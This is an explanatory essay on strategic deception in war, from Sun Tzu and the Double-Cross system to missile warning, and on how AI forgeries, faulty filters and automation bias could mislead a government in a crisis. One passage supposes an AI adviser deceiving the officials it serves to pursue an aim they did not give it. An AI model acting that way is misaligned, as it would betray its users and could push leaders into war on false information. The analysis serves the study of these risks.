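# Wartime deception and the risk of AI misleading governments in a crisis

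## What strategic deception is and how a warning reaches a leader

Strategic deception is an effort to make a state's leaders or commanders believe something false so that they act, or fail to act, to the deceiver's advantage. Sun Tzu recommended deceiving the enemy in China in the fourth century BC, and in the Second World War Britain and Germany both used deception to hide where and when they would attack. The subject matters again because AI can produce convincing false pictures, voices and documents, and because armed forces have begun using AI in the offices that watch for an attack. A government that believes something false in a crisis may start a war by mistake or fail to prepare for one that is coming. How much AI adds to that danger depends on how deception has worked on people so far and how a warning travels from a spy or a sensor to the person who decides.

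### Deception, surprise and honest error

*Multidisciplinary Perspectives on Military Deception* (Daniel, Herbig and colleagues, 1980), a study written for the CIA, calls a deception strategic if it affects the outcome of a war or a campaign, and tactical if it affects a single battle. The deceiver wants to shape what the target believes, then to influence what the target does, and finally to gain from it. On this account a deception succeeds only if the deceiver gains, though writers often credit it with success once the target believed the story. It is hard to prove that a gain came from the deception. Egypt planted signs of calm before it attacked Israel in 1973, but Israeli intelligence might have misjudged Egypt just as badly without them.

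Surprise can happen without deception. The economist Thomas Schelling listed its causes in the foreword to a book on Pearl Harbor, which SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018) reprints in part. They include dangers that everyone assumes someone else is handling, procrastination, and decisions that drag on because officials disagree. New actions by the enemy come near the end of the list, next to bad luck.

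Propaganda differs from strategic deception in that it targets the public. A false newspaper story meant to sway its readers is propaganda, but the same story is deception if its author expects a foreign intelligence service to pass it to a general. The US Army's 2019 deception manual, which the Federation of American Scientists summarised, forbids planners from targeting the American public, Congress or news media.

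An honest error is a false belief that nobody set out to create, such as one caused by a misread photograph or a broken circuit. It can do as much harm as a lie. But a deceiver may study the checks that a staff runs and work around them, so a safeguard that catches most errors can still fail against an enemy. This is a reason to distinguish error from deception when AI can produce both.

Deception comes in two types. One increases ambiguity, so that the target hesitates or spreads its forces thin. Before the invasion of Sicily in 1943, the British threatened other Mediterranean coasts and twice postponed the fake landings, which left the Germans unsure of both place and date. The other type makes the target certain of something false. In 1941 Germany passed off its build-up on the Soviet border as an exercise linked to an invasion of Britain, and Stalin, who expected an ultimatum before any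 attack, dismissed the warnings. Most cases fall between the two. Daniel and colleagues place even the D-Day deception only about three-quarters of the way towards false certainty, because the Germans also kept troops along the rest of the coast. The Army manual matches confusion to leaders who avoid risk, and false certainty to strong-minded leaders who accept it.

### Signals, noise and the two ways to be wrong

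Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian at the RAND Corporation, supplied the standard terms for describing the target's side of the problem. A signal is evidence that points to what the enemy will really do, and noise is everything else that arrives with it and points elsewhere or nowhere. Wohlstetter writes in *Pearl Harbor* that American agencies held many of the signals in 1941, but they held them separately, among other signs that Japan would strike south or into Siberia. Bureaucratic routine slowed some of the signals, and secrecy rules kept others from getting through. A deceiver can add noise to make the target hesitate, or supply a false signal to make the target certain.

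Any warning system can produce false alarms, which are warnings of attacks that are not happening, and missed warnings, which are real attacks that the system fails to report or the leader fails to believe. With evidence of a given quality, a staff can reduce one only by accepting more of the other, because it can change only how much evidence it requires before warning. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* treats this as an analyst's choice between alerting a leader now and waiting to learn more. In the simplest version, if *p* is the probability of an attack, the analyst should warn once *p*/(1 − *p*) exceeds the harm from a false alarm divided by the harm from a missed warning. If a missed warning is 99 times as harmful, the analyst should warn at any chance of attack above 1%.

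That calculation leaves out the effect of false alarms on the next warning. Grabo (2002), who spent three decades as a US warning analyst, gives two examples in *Anticipating Surprise*. For at least a year before North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, a report arrived about once a month that it would attack on a particular date, and the one for June got no more credence than the others. Grabo suspects that North Korean or Soviet intelligence planted most of these reports, though nobody can now establish it. If so, a deceiver used false alarms to get a real warning ignored. In 1969, analysts forecast for eight weeks running that North Vietnam would launch an offensive in Laos. They then dropped the forecast because readers had begun to question it, although the analysts still thought it was right. They renewed it in January, and the attack came in February.

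Wohlstetter advised governments not to wait for clarity before acting. The Washington Examiner's *First Lady of Intelligence* reports that she urged them to plan actions in advance that are "right and feasible in response to ambiguous signals", including signals that may turn out to be false. Steps that take few resources and can be reversed make a false alarm less harmful, so a staff can warn earlier.

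### Invasion warning, over weeks or months

The warning chain is the series of steps from a sensor or source, through analysts and briefers, to the leader's decision and the resulting order. Copple (2024), in *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, takes a version of it from the strategist Thomas Mahnken, in which intelligence services observe or miss an enemy action, analysts interpret it correctly or incorrectly, leaders act or do not, and their action helps or fails to help.

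A warning begins with collection. An army preparing to invade has to move troops, fuel and ammunition, and each movement may show up in some channel, meaning any route by which information reaches the target, such as an agent, an intercept, a satellite image, a diplomat or a news report. The people who monitor these channels usually have time to look again or ask another source, but they miss whatever nobody told them to look for. In 1973 Israeli intelligence watched Egyptian airfields because it expected any war to open with a bombing campaign. Egypt had decided to send ground troops across the Suez Canal instead.

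Analysts then interpret the evidence through their preconceptions, the beliefs they already held about an opponent. A report can reach them garbled, or arrive intact and still be misread or dismissed. They may have weeks to compare it with older material, which Grabo thinks often matters more than the latest item. But in a crisis, when they need time most, they have less of it, because the number of items an analyst ought to deal with can rise tenfold.

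Supervisors, editors and interagency committees, whom Daniel and colleagues call gatekeepers, stand between the analysts and the leader. They cut and combine the analysts' reports, which loses detail and dissent. According to Grabo, several pieces of highly relevant information never reached senior officials before the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968, partly because there was too much to report. Gatekeepers also add caveats, and a committee that wants unanimity tends to weaken a judgement. A busy reader who reads only the first paragraph may miss the ominous phrase in the ninth.

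The last step is reaching the leader. Grabo argues that a warning does not exist until the policymaker has received it and knows it is a warning. Even then, the leader may not act on it. American and allied troops first met Chinese forces in Korea in late October 1950. By 15 November an interagency committee in Washington had given what Grabo considers substantial warning of a major intervention, but nobody had ordered the advance towards the Chinese border to stop by the time the Chinese offensive began on 26 November.

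Before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the warning chain worked for some governments and failed for others. American and British intelligence warned their leaders three months ahead, and Russian field hospitals near the border were a further sign on 19 February, days before the attack. Copple notes that France and Germany were still caught off guard because they did not believe Putin was serious.

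Even after months of warning, the outcome can depend on a single phone call. At 7:02 on the morning of the Pearl Harbor attack, army radar on Oahu picked up the approaching aircraft. The officer on duty mistook them for American bombers due from the mainland, told the operators to ignore them, and did not radio the aircraft to check.

### Missile warning, in minutes

A missile from Russia would reach the United States in about 30 minutes, and one from a submarine near the coast might take half as long, according to the Congressional Research Service, which briefs the US Congress. The same steps have to happen within that time.

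Satellites detect the heat of a launch shortly after it happens, and ground radars detect the missile itself some minutes later. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) describes the rule that the assessment draws on two independent sources that rely on different physics, so something that fools an infrared sensor will probably not fool a radar. But the sensors record only heat and movement, so they don't show the intent behind a launch.

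Computers pass the data to command posts, chiefly NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack. Its duty director contacts the sensor sites while the Pentagon opens a conference call, as Air & Space Forces Magazine describes. The best public figures on this stage are old. Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, counted the calls from January 1979 to June 1980:

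| Type of conference | Who joins | Number held |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | Duty officers | 3,703 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | Duty officers | 147 |
| Threat assessment | Senior commanders | 4 |
| Missile attack | All senior personnel, including the president | 0 |

The designers made the warning system sensitive so that it would not miss a launch, and accepted thousands of harmless detections. People then filtered these detections quickly. In March 1980, the projected path of a Soviet test missile included Alaska and the tip of Oregon. A memorandum published by the National Security Archive records that the conference about the launch ended after five minutes, once the staff knew that the missiles had come down in Kamchatka.

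A faulty chip caused the false alert of 3 June 1980 by replacing some of the zeros in NORAD's routine messages with 2s, so the error entered the warning chain after the sensors. At about 2:26 a.m. a display at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the American bombers, showed two submarine-launched missiles, and eighteen seconds later it showed more. Bomber crews started their engines. Within minutes staff at every command post had concluded that the data were wrong, because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and displays at different posts showed different attacks. Some sensor data also reached the staff without passing through NORAD, which let them catch the error. Hart and Goldwater questioned whether the same officers, busy tracing bad data, would have recognised a real attack that followed it.

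If a warning gets this far, the president joins an emergency conference and hears an assessment and a set of prepared options, with little chance to examine the underlying evidence. Estimates of the time left differ. The Congressional Research Service cites some analysts who put it at less than ten minutes. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) quotes a figure of three to seven minutes from an account of a false alarm in November 1979. Test software had simulated an attack, and the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, came within a minute of calling President Carter about it. Lewis's *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?* allows two or three minutes at best. These limits apply to firing back before the missiles land. A president can also wait, since submarines at sea would probably survive, so the deadline is partly a matter of policy.

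### Where AI could mislead the chain

People outside the warning chain can use AI to deceive those in it. They could use synthetic media, meaning images, video, voices or documents that AI has generated or altered, to supply a false intercept or imitate an official's voice. A forgery that enters through an ordinary channel still has to get past collectors, analysts and gatekeepers, but a phone call to a leader that imitates an official may bypass them all.

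AI tools could also mislead the staff who use them, either through error or because an enemy has corrupted the tools. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, reports that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit plans software to combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and find connections that analysts miss, and that Northrop Grumman has worked on software to discard false missile tracks. Either could reduce false alarms, but a filter that discards more false tracks may also discard a real one. And in June 1980 the officers found the error by comparing separate feeds, which they could not have done if software had merged the feeds before anyone saw them.

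Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, adds that there is very little data from nuclear crises to train AI systems on. Messmer also notes that operators may lack the time or information to challenge a wrong answer, the way a Soviet officer challenged a satellite report of American missiles in 1983. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, would make such challenges even rarer.

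Finally, an AI adviser, a system that analyses, summarises or recommends for people in the chain, might mislead them to pursue an aim its users did not give it, even without a foreign service's involvement. Such a system would take over the gatekeepers' position, with fewer people after it to notice the deception. US policy since 2022 has been to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. That prevents a machine from launching on its own, but the human could still act on false information.

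People who have studied wartime deception disagree about what it implies for AI. Some think deception usually works, and that AI will make it easier and therefore more common. Others think it works only when the deceiver controls much of what the target sees, and that easily made forgeries don't give the deceiver that control. A third group thinks leaders and their staffs mostly mislead themselves, and that an enemy's lies matter less than what they already wanted to believe. The newest view is that the AI adviser itself could be the deceiver.

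## The view that deception usually works and AI makes it cheaper

People who hold this view start from the history of surprise attacks, in which attackers who tried to deceive their opponents nearly always achieved surprise, even against intelligence services that had received warnings. Psychologists can explain much of their success by ordinary habits of thought, which training does little to change.

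### Whaley's count of surprise attacks

Most of the numbers in this debate come from Barton Whaley, an American scholar of deception. In *Stratagem*, Whaley (1969) tried to list every strategic surprise or deception that opened a war, campaign or major battle between 1914 and 1968, and found 68 cases. He added 47 smaller, tactical examples and, for comparison, 53 operations that involved neither surprise nor deception. He defined deception and surprise independently, so a case could involve one without the other.

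*Deception Maxims*, a CIA research paper from April 1980, analysed a larger version of the data, covering 232 engagements from 1914 to 1973. Attackers used deception in 131 of them and achieved surprise in 123 of those, or 94%. The paper also separated deceptions that fitted the target's preconceptions from those that did not. Whaley's own tables, which cover 167 operations, give a rate of surprise for attackers who attempted no deception.

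| Engagements | Surprise | No surprise | Share with surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception that fitted preconceptions (CIA paper) | 106 | 4 | 96% |
| Deception that did not fit them (CIA paper) | 17 | 4 | 81% |
| Any deception (Whaley) | 76 | 8 | 90% |
| No deception (Whaley) | 30 | 53 | 36% |

In Whaley's data, attackers who used deception were two and a half times as likely to achieve surprise as those who did not (90% against 36%). The 36% is much less reliable than the 90%, because it depends on how many ordinary battles Whaley chose to include. Whaley calls operations with neither surprise nor deception "grossly under-represented". Including ten times as many of them would lower the rate of surprise without deception to about 5%, which would make deception look even more useful. In the CIA paper's figures, deceptions failed 4% of the time when they fitted the target's beliefs and 19%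 of the time when they did not, though each rate is based on only four failures.

Attackers who achieved surprise also did better on casualties. Leaving out the most extreme tenth of cases, Whaley found that defenders lost about 6.3 men for each attacker lost when the attack combined surprise with deception, 2.0 with surprise alone, and 1.1 with neither. *Thinking Through Deception on the Electromagnetic Spectrum* (Posey and Zesinger, 2025) and American joint doctrine still cite these ratios. They are evidence of whether the deceiver gained anything, which achieving surprise does not show by itself. But Whaley's introduction to the 2007 reprint lists lopsided casualties as a clue that surprise or deception was present, so some of the link may come from how Whaley identified cases.

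Whaley found some warning of the attack in every strategic case, but leaks did not save the victims. In ten cases, detailed plans reached the victim beforehand. Victims believed all five sets of fabricated plans and rejected four of the five genuine sets as fabrications. Ten cases are too few for a reliable rate, but they suggest that intelligence services were poor at telling a planted document from a real one.

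Whaley also expected better surveillance to make deception more important, because an attacker who can no longer hide an army has to mislead whoever is watching. Among the land operations in the collection, the share that achieved surprise rose from 48% in the First World War to 68% in the Second, while the share that did so without deception fell from 22% to 14%. If that trend continued, satellites and AI image analysis would not make surprise obsolete.

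### Why careful analysts keep believing

In *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception*, CIA veteran Heuer (1981) used psychology experiments to explain results like Whaley's. He described how an honest, hard-working analyst can end up protecting a false belief.

Intelligence analysts begin with an expectation, and the more ambiguous the evidence is, the more that expectation determines how they interpret it. They work with more ambiguous evidence than most people do. Trucks moving towards a border, for example, could be part of an exercise or an invasion.

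Analysts also see information early, when it is vaguest. In experiments, people who first saw a blurred image had trouble recognising it even after it became clearer. So an analyst who has followed a crisis from the first rumours may read the latest report less accurately than a policymaker who has just started paying attention.

Heuer says leaders most need interpretation in the two or three days after an event, before much solid information exists. The analyst therefore has to rely on ideas about how the country involved normally behaves. Once the judgement is in writing, both the analyst and the office have an interest in defending it.

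Later evidence arrives in small pieces. One more convoy is not enough to overturn the judgement, so the analyst fits it into the existing picture, and nobody considers all the convoys together. A classified American review of the 1973 Middle East war found this pattern among analysts, who had hastily compared each day's reports with the previous day's and produced assessments in what Heuer calls "assembly line fashion".

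So a deceiver can reinforce a belief far more easily than change one. Deception planners call this Magruder's principle, after a Confederate general who in 1862 marched the same troops about in view of a Union commander who already thought he was outnumbered. Its best-known use was before D-Day. According to the US Army's *FM 90-2*, an older field manual on battlefield deception, Hitler and most of his senior advisers already expected the Allies to land near Calais. The Allies knew this from intercepts and built their false story around it.

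People can keep believing something after the evidence for it has been discredited. In one experiment, people tried to tell real suicide notes from invented ones and received scores that had nothing to do with their answers. The experimenters then admitted that the scores were fake, but people who had received high scores still thought they were good at the task. In wartime, British intelligence once tried to expose one of the German agents it controlled, to make the others look more reliable. The Germans refused to believe that the agent had changed sides, however blatantly he behaved.

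Heuer doubts that collecting more intelligence would help much. In experiments, extra information generally made people more confident but not more accurate, because they interpreted it in light of what they already expected.

Heuer admits that laboratory findings may not carry over to intelligence work, and that proving these causes lay behind any particular historical mistake is hard. Experienced analysts who discussed the experiments in his classes thought the findings matched their work, which gives the theory some support but does not test it. The CIA paper's 81% success rate for deceptions that went against the target's beliefs also fits the theory poorly. If people resist changing their minds as strongly as Heuer says, more than four of those 21 deceptions should have failed. Perhaps planners attempted them only when they had unusually good means of persuasion.

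### False alarms, precedents and Betts's argument

A deceiver can also create the expectation it later exploits. Planners call this conditioning, and it works because people overlook small changes and stop reacting to familiar events. In February 1942, three German warships escaped from Brest through the English Channel while German stations jammed British radar. The Germans had jammed the radars at the same time each day beforehand, so the operators had come to blame atmospheric conditions and did not recognize the heavy jamming as a warning.

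The British did something similar in August 1943. For some time they had sent Mosquito bombers to Berlin along the same route. On the night they attacked the rocket research site at Peenemünde, eight Mosquitoes flew that route again and drew 203 German fighters to Berlin. The main force of 597 bombers lost 40 aircraft. According to an estimate in a German account written after the war, the force might have lost 160 more without the ruse.

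Repeated false alarms have a similar effect on people who watch for an attack. In Whaley's data, the attacker achieved surprise in 17 of the 20 operations that followed at least one false alert, or 85%, against 59% of the rest. Most surprises happened without any false alert, so false alerts helped attackers but were not necessary. Attackers did not plant all of them, and a staff can lose faith in a good source without anyone having lied to it. In at least five of the 17 cases, some of the warnings were accurate when a spy sent them, but the enemy then postponed the attack. Richard Sorge, a Soviet spy in Tokyo, was among the sources who lost credibility in this way just before their final, correct warnings. About 44% of the operations Whaley studied started late.

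Heuer adds that people whose job is to watch for an attack tend to overestimate its likelihood because they have rehearsed it so often. They are hard to persuade that nothing is happening unless false alarms have desensitized them. This applies directly to missile warning.

People also draw firm conclusions from very few precedents. Germany had made demands of Austria, Czechoslovakia and Poland before moving against them, so in 1941 it seemed reasonable for Stalin to expect an ultimatum. The Army manual warns that past behaviour may be a bad guide when the stakes are higher, because an opponent may have saved its best deception for that occasion.

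The political scientist Richard Betts argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that no reform of intelligence services could eliminate these mistakes. He thought failures came more often from psychology and politics than from poor organisation, and that each remedy created a new problem. For example, analysts who always assume the worst raise so many false alarms that leaders stop listening, and an official whose job is to argue against every consensus soon becomes easy to ignore.

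The political scientist Abraham Ben-Zvi studied five surprise attacks, including Pearl Harbor and the 1973 war, and found that each time analysts had discounted signs of attack because they trusted their broader assumptions about the enemy. He recommended giving such signs more weight. Heuer replied that Ben-Zvi had left out the occasions when analysts correctly dismissed alarming signs as a bluff or an exercise. Always following the advice would produce more false alarms, and nobody can know beforehand which signs point to a real attack. Betts's argument is compatible with reforms that make an intelligence service fail less often, but it gives holders of this view a reason to expect that some deceptions will succeed however well a staff prepares.

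### What AI would add

Easier forgery could hardly raise a success rate of 94% much further, but it could change who attempts deception and how often. The US Army manual lists Germany's pretended invasion of Britain in 1941 among deceptions that failed. The cover story involved a landing by eight infantry divisions, but the Germans could spare only five landing barges and ten fishing boats. With AI they could have forged photographs of a fleet and matching radio traffic, but a British pilot flying over the harbours would still have seen very few ships.

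Tailoring probably matters more than cost, if Heuer is right about preconceptions. Deceivers used to need good intelligence about what an enemy leader believed. A language model can read years of a leader's speeches and posts and draft evidence to match. *How AI-enabled corruption of the information environment might lead to an increased risk of nuclear escalation*, an article carried by the Genetic Literacy Project (2026), calls AI disinformation "tailored, scalable" and able to exploit weaknesses in nuclear warning systems. Detector Media's *Artificial intelligence is intensifying the disinformation war*, a summary of a 2025 *Foreign Affairs* article, reports that governments, chiefly China's and Russia's, already use AI for personalised disinformation campaigns. These campaigns are propaganda, however. Public statements may also differ from what a leader privately expects, and before D-Day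 the Allies learned the enemy leader's private expectations from intercepts.

AI could also produce more false evidence than a staff can check. The Army manual gives a simple model of why quantity helps. If an attacker can plausibly threaten *n* places, and the defender can guard only one and has no way to choose between them, the attack falls on an unguarded place with probability 1 − 1/*n*. That is one half for two places and nine tenths for ten. But each threat has to be believable. The planners of the Sicily landings dropped several fake threats because the Germans would have struggled to believe so many, and because Sicily would have stood out as almost the only target not under threat. Easier forgery would not have removed that limit. A flood of forgeries might do more harm by using up analysts' time, especially in a crisis.

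*How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday* (Dumbacher 2025) applies these worries to nuclear weapons. An American president can order a nuclear strike without consulting anyone, and nobody can recall a missile after launch. Officials trying to confirm a warning look at satellite data and leaders' recent statements, but also at social media and foreign news, so a forgery could influence their check without tampering with any sensor. It could also reach the president directly by phone. Dumbacher imagines a leader who has just watched a fake video and mistakes a Russian missile test for the start of an attack. The test is real, and the forgery only has to affect how the leader interprets it. In Heuer's account, people read this sort of ambiguous evidence according to what they expect.

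Dumbacher is equally worried about unintended errors by AI systems and about automation bias among advisers. Dumbacher would keep AI out of early warning altogether and put accuracy before speed. The article has weaker evidence that forgeries can mislead a government. The two wartime deepfakes it describes, of Volodymyr Zelensky in 2022 and Vladimir Putin in 2023, circulated among the public, and it names no government that moved its forces because of a forgery. The time a leader has to decide may also vary, from minutes in some situations to days or weeks in others, according to the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*.

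Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, also expects AI to help deceivers but draws a more hopeful conclusion in *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023). He argues that a state can use AI to make decoys and false signals that confuse an enemy's search for its mobile missiles and submarines. Some strategists had feared that AI would let an attacker find all of these weapons and destroy them in one attack. If deception leaves the attacker unable to trust its picture of the enemy's forces, it has less reason to strike first, so deception could make nuclear deterrence more stable.

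Geist and Dumbacher could both be right, because they describe different kinds of deception. Geist describes hiding weapons from a state that is considering an attack, whereas Dumbacher describes making a state believe that an attack on it has begun. A country could become safer from a planned first strike and also more likely to start a war by mistake.

### How well the evidence holds up

The 90% and 94% success rates are probably too high. Whaley writes in the 2007 introduction that only six of the cases came already labelled as deception. Whaley found the others by looking closely for deception whenever a source reported surprise. Whaley did not search battles without surprise in the same way, so some of the 53 "neither" operations may have involved a failed deception that no historian noticed. If 20 of them did, the success rate for deception would fall from 90% to 73%, and the rate of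 surprise without deception would rise from 36% to 48%. Deception would still look useful, but the gap between the two rates would be less than half as wide.

The tactical examples are a convenience sample, and Whaley says they are neither a statistical sample nor a complete list. Leaving them out makes little difference, since 49 of the 56 strategic deceptions (88%) achieved surprise. The strategic list cannot show how often operations achieve surprise without deception, because it includes only operations that involved surprise or deception, so every case without deception is a surprise by definition.

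Defenders of the view can answer that historians would have to have missed an implausible number of failures. The CIA paper's success rate would fall to one half only if they had recorded eight failed deceptions and overlooked another 115. Whaley later gave a more cautious estimate, quoted by Posey and Zesinger, that deception has at least an 80% chance of leading to surprise. That seems fair for the strategic cases.

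It is harder to show that the deception caused the surprise. Whaley lists secrecy, the victim's preconceptions and slow reactions as other causes, and a careful attacker will use secrecy and speed as well as deception. If the victim already believed the false story, as in most of these cases, it might have been surprised anyway. The D-Day deceptions included a fake threat to Norway, and when German troops stayed there, the British concluded that the Germans had believed the threat. According to the Army manual, Hitler kept them there because he considered Norway his "zone of destiny". Whaley's count doesn't show this failure because it treats D-Day as a single success.

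Individual cases can provide better evidence of cause than the totals. At Peenemünde the German fighters followed the decoys to Berlin, and it is hard to see why else they would have gone there. Cases like this show that deception can work, but not how often it changed the outcome.

The strategic cases all come from the opening of a war, campaign or major battle, and the deceiver was usually hiding when or where a real attack would come. They are good evidence that deception can cause a missed warning. The biggest gap for anyone worried about AI is that they provide very little evidence about whether a forger could convince a government of an attack that is not happening, which is what Dumbacher fears most. By Heuer's reasoning, a forger should find it hard to convince a leader who does not expect war, and much easier to convince one who already expects it after weeks of crisis.

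Other critics think governments will adapt. Wilde (2025), in *Pyrite or Panic*, accepts that deepfakes have become easier to make and harder to recognise, but looks more to institutions than to detection software for protection. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* raises the possibility that the risks of AI will make leaders more careful about using it in early warning. Both arguments are plausible, and Whaley's data, which end decades before deepfakes, cannot rule them out.

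But suspicion also causes mistakes. In November 1977 Israeli military intelligence judged that President Sadat's offer to visit Jerusalem was most likely a trick to cover preparations for an Egyptian attack. The offer was genuine, and Sadat came. Heuer thinks that such errors may be common and that historians seldom study them. When analysts distrust all their evidence, they rely more on what they already believed and first throw out the reports that contradict it. If leaders learn that any photograph or recording could be fake, they may dismiss a real warning themselves, and a deceiver may not need to forge anything.

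## The view that deception depends on controlling what the target sees

Whaley's success rates cover only deceptions that somebody carried out, so they do not show how many governments could have done so. Some writers on deception think very few could. They argue that a deceiver needs controlled channels, which the target trusts even though the deceiver decides their content. It also needs feedback on whether the target received the false story and believed it. Britain had both by 1944, after about four years of work, and most of the case for this view is based on how Britain got them.

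### The Double-Cross system

From September 1940 Germany sent spies to Britain by parachute and by boat. MI5, the British security service, caught nearly all of them and let some choose between working for Britain and facing a trial that could end in execution. Those who agreed kept sending Germany reports, which MI5 officers now wrote or approved. In January 1941 the Twenty Committee, named for the double cross in the Roman numeral XX, began deciding which true facts the agents could give away. The Federation of American Scientists' *Fortitude South*, a US Army article, gives the now usual view that Britain caught or turned every German spy in the country. From December 1941 British codebreakers could also read the machine cipher of the Abwehr, the German military intelligence service, so its messages would probably have revealed any spy MI5 had missed.

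The most useful agent, Juan Pujol, was a Spaniard who hated Nazism and volunteered to spy for Britain in 1941. British officials turned him away three times. He then got the Germans to recruit him, told them he was leaving for England, and went to Lisbon instead. According to MI5's *Agent GARBO*, he wrote reports there about Britain, which he had never visited, using a guidebook and some magazines from the library. The Germans noticed nothing odd even when one report mentioned men in Glasgow who would do anything for "a litre of wine".

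MI5 brought Pujol to London in April 1942, gave him the codename Garbo and paired him with a Spanish-speaking officer, Tomás Harris. The two invented 27 sub-agents, each with a life story, and wrote 315 letters averaging 2,000 words. Everything had to fit the network's earlier reports, and other officials had to approve it.

They earned the Germans' trust mainly with true reports that came too late to help. Before the Allied landings in North Africa in November 1942, one invented agent reported a convoy leaving the Clyde in Mediterranean camouflage. The letter was postmarked well before the landings, but MI5 timed it to arrive too late for the Germans to use. The Germans replied that they were sorry about the delay and that the reports were magnificent. Garbo's network sent so much material that, in the judgement of the British official history, the Germans in Spain stopped trying to get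 more spies into Britain. The network therefore helped to keep out spies whom Britain might not have controlled.

The invented agents were also a way to learn what the Germans knew and wanted. While still in Lisbon, Pujol had offered the Germans a man who could set up a submarine refuelling base in Venezuela, to find out whether their submarines were already refuelling in the Caribbean. They turned the offer down. The same invented man was later used to find out whether they wanted an agent in Northern Ireland. The Germans' questions were useful too, since people rarely ask about what they already know.

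### The invented army and the message of 9 June

Fortitude South was the plan to make Germany expect the main Allied landing near Calais. Its second, harder aim was to keep the Germans believing, even after Allied troops landed in Normandy, that the main landing was still to come, so that the German troops near Calais would stay there rather than join the battle.

To make a second landing seem credible, the Allies invented the First US Army Group and pretended it was stationed in Kent and Essex under General George Patton, whom the Germans respected. MI5 counts eleven non-existent divisions in it, or 150,000 men. Radio operators imitated its traffic, and the Allies left dummy landing craft, shown in an English Heritage photograph, in estuaries for German pilots to see. Double agents supplied other details in fragments, so that German analysts would put the picture together themselves. One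 of these agents was Roman Czerniawski, a Pole codenamed Brutus. The British government historians' *What's the context* (2014) describes how he, like Garbo, reported from an imaginary network.

In its last estimate before the invasion, on 31 May 1944, the German army's intelligence branch for the western front counted 79 Allied divisions in Britain, when there were about 38. The historian Steven Zaloga, in an extract in Osprey Publishing's *Allied Deception Prior to D-Day* (2019), writes that the branch correctly located about 27 of the real divisions and added more than 40 that did not exist. Other German estimates varied widely, and NDU Press (2021) gives a range from 10 divisions to 70.

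Zaloga also explains why the branch could not correct its mistake. German aircraft rarely got through to photograph the camps. Listening to Allied radio made the mistake worse, because the invented divisions were transmitting while real ones could stay silent and use telephone lines. Most of the recent prisoners had been captured in Italy and knew little about forces in Britain.

MI5 arranged for Garbo to begin D-Day with a true warning to the Germans. He would tell them at three in the morning on 6 June that troops were leaving, when it was too late for them to do much about it. The German operator missed the appointment, and Garbo's angry complaint made him look more reliable.

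Three days later, Garbo sent the message that the whole network had been built up to send. He reported that he had met his agents, that Patton's army group had not moved, and that Normandy was a diversion to help a coming assault near Calais. According to one history quoted in Coldspur's *The Mystery of the Undetected Radios (Part 8)*, the transmission lasted two hours and two minutes, dangerously long for a real spy to stay on the air. Another history quoted there adds that Garbo used a powerful set, which did not make the Abwehr suspicious either. Britain's control of the channel therefore depended partly on German carelessness.

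Garbo's controller in Madrid passed the report to Berlin, and British codebreakers read it on the way. BBC News' *The piece of paper that fooled Hitler* reproduces the decrypt. Few deceivers have had such feedback, though it proved only that the report had reached Berlin. Other decrypts came closer to showing that the Germans believed the deception. In late May Hitler had told the Japanese ambassador that about eighty divisions were waiting in England and that the main attack would probably come across the Strait of Dover after diversions elsewhere. The ambassador reported this to Tokyo in a cipher that the Allies could read, so they knew before D-Day that Hitler was counting the invented divisions.

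MI5 states that the Germans kept two armoured and 19 infantry divisions near Calais throughout July and August. Daniel and colleagues write that the delay lasted six weeks after D-Day. At the end of July the Germans told Garbo that Hitler had awarded him the Iron Cross.

### Planning what the target will do

British deceivers had learned from an earlier mistake to think about the enemy's actions first. At the end of 1940, General Archibald Wavell, who commanded British forces in the Middle East, was preparing to attack Italian-held Eritrea from Sudan. Dudley Clarke, Wavell's deception officer, planned Operation Camilla to make the Italians instead expect an attack on British Somaliland, which they had captured that August. Clarke hoped they would send reinforcements there, away from Eritrea.

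The Italians believed the story, but they decided they could not hold British Somaliland against a serious attack. They began to pull troops out and sent some to Eritrea, where the real attack was coming. Clarke had told them what to expect without working out how they would respond. From then on, he asked generals what they wanted the enemy to do, and would not accept an answer about what they wanted it to think.

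Operation Cockade in 1943 had a clear aim and still failed. The Allies pretended to prepare landings in Norway, in Brittany and near Boulogne, to keep German divisions in western Europe and to draw German fighters into an air battle in which many would be shot down. In early September a fleet sailed towards Boulogne and turned back. Few German aircraft met it, and during the operation Germany moved divisions from France to Italy and the Eastern Front.

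Controlled agents had supported Cockade as well. Garbo's network promoted the British 9th Armoured Division as a likely invasion force, and the Germans took a lively interest in it but did not keep more troops in France as a result. The Allies had too few landing craft for the invasion they were pretending to prepare, and the Royal Navy refused to risk battleships as bait. So a German officer could believe Garbo's reports about the division and still conclude that no invasion was coming that year.

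Bacon, in *Second World War Deception*, includes Cockade among six large Allied operations. He describes how the Allies began the war with undeveloped ideas about deception and became skilled through trial and error, which fits the idea of deception as a craft. Godson and Wirtz (2000) generalize Clarke's lesson in *Strategic Denial and Deception*. They argue that the deceiver has to decide in advance how the target should behave, and predict how it will react if the deception works and if it fails. They warn that planners are prone to wishful thinking about this.

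Fortitude South depended on a reaction that was easier to produce than the ones Camilla and Cockade depended on. The Germans only had to leave their troops where they were, which undecided commanders tend to do anyway. Someone who wants a government to launch an attack has to provoke drastic action and predict which of many drastic actions the government will choose.

### How many channels a deceiver must control

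R. V. Jones, a physicist who ran scientific intelligence for the British air staff, noticed that fakes are much easier to detect when people examine them in several ways at once. He thought telephone hoaxes were easy because the hoaxer has only a voice to imitate. The strips of metal foil that British bombers dropped to confuse German radar worked best where the defenders relied on radar operating at a single frequency.

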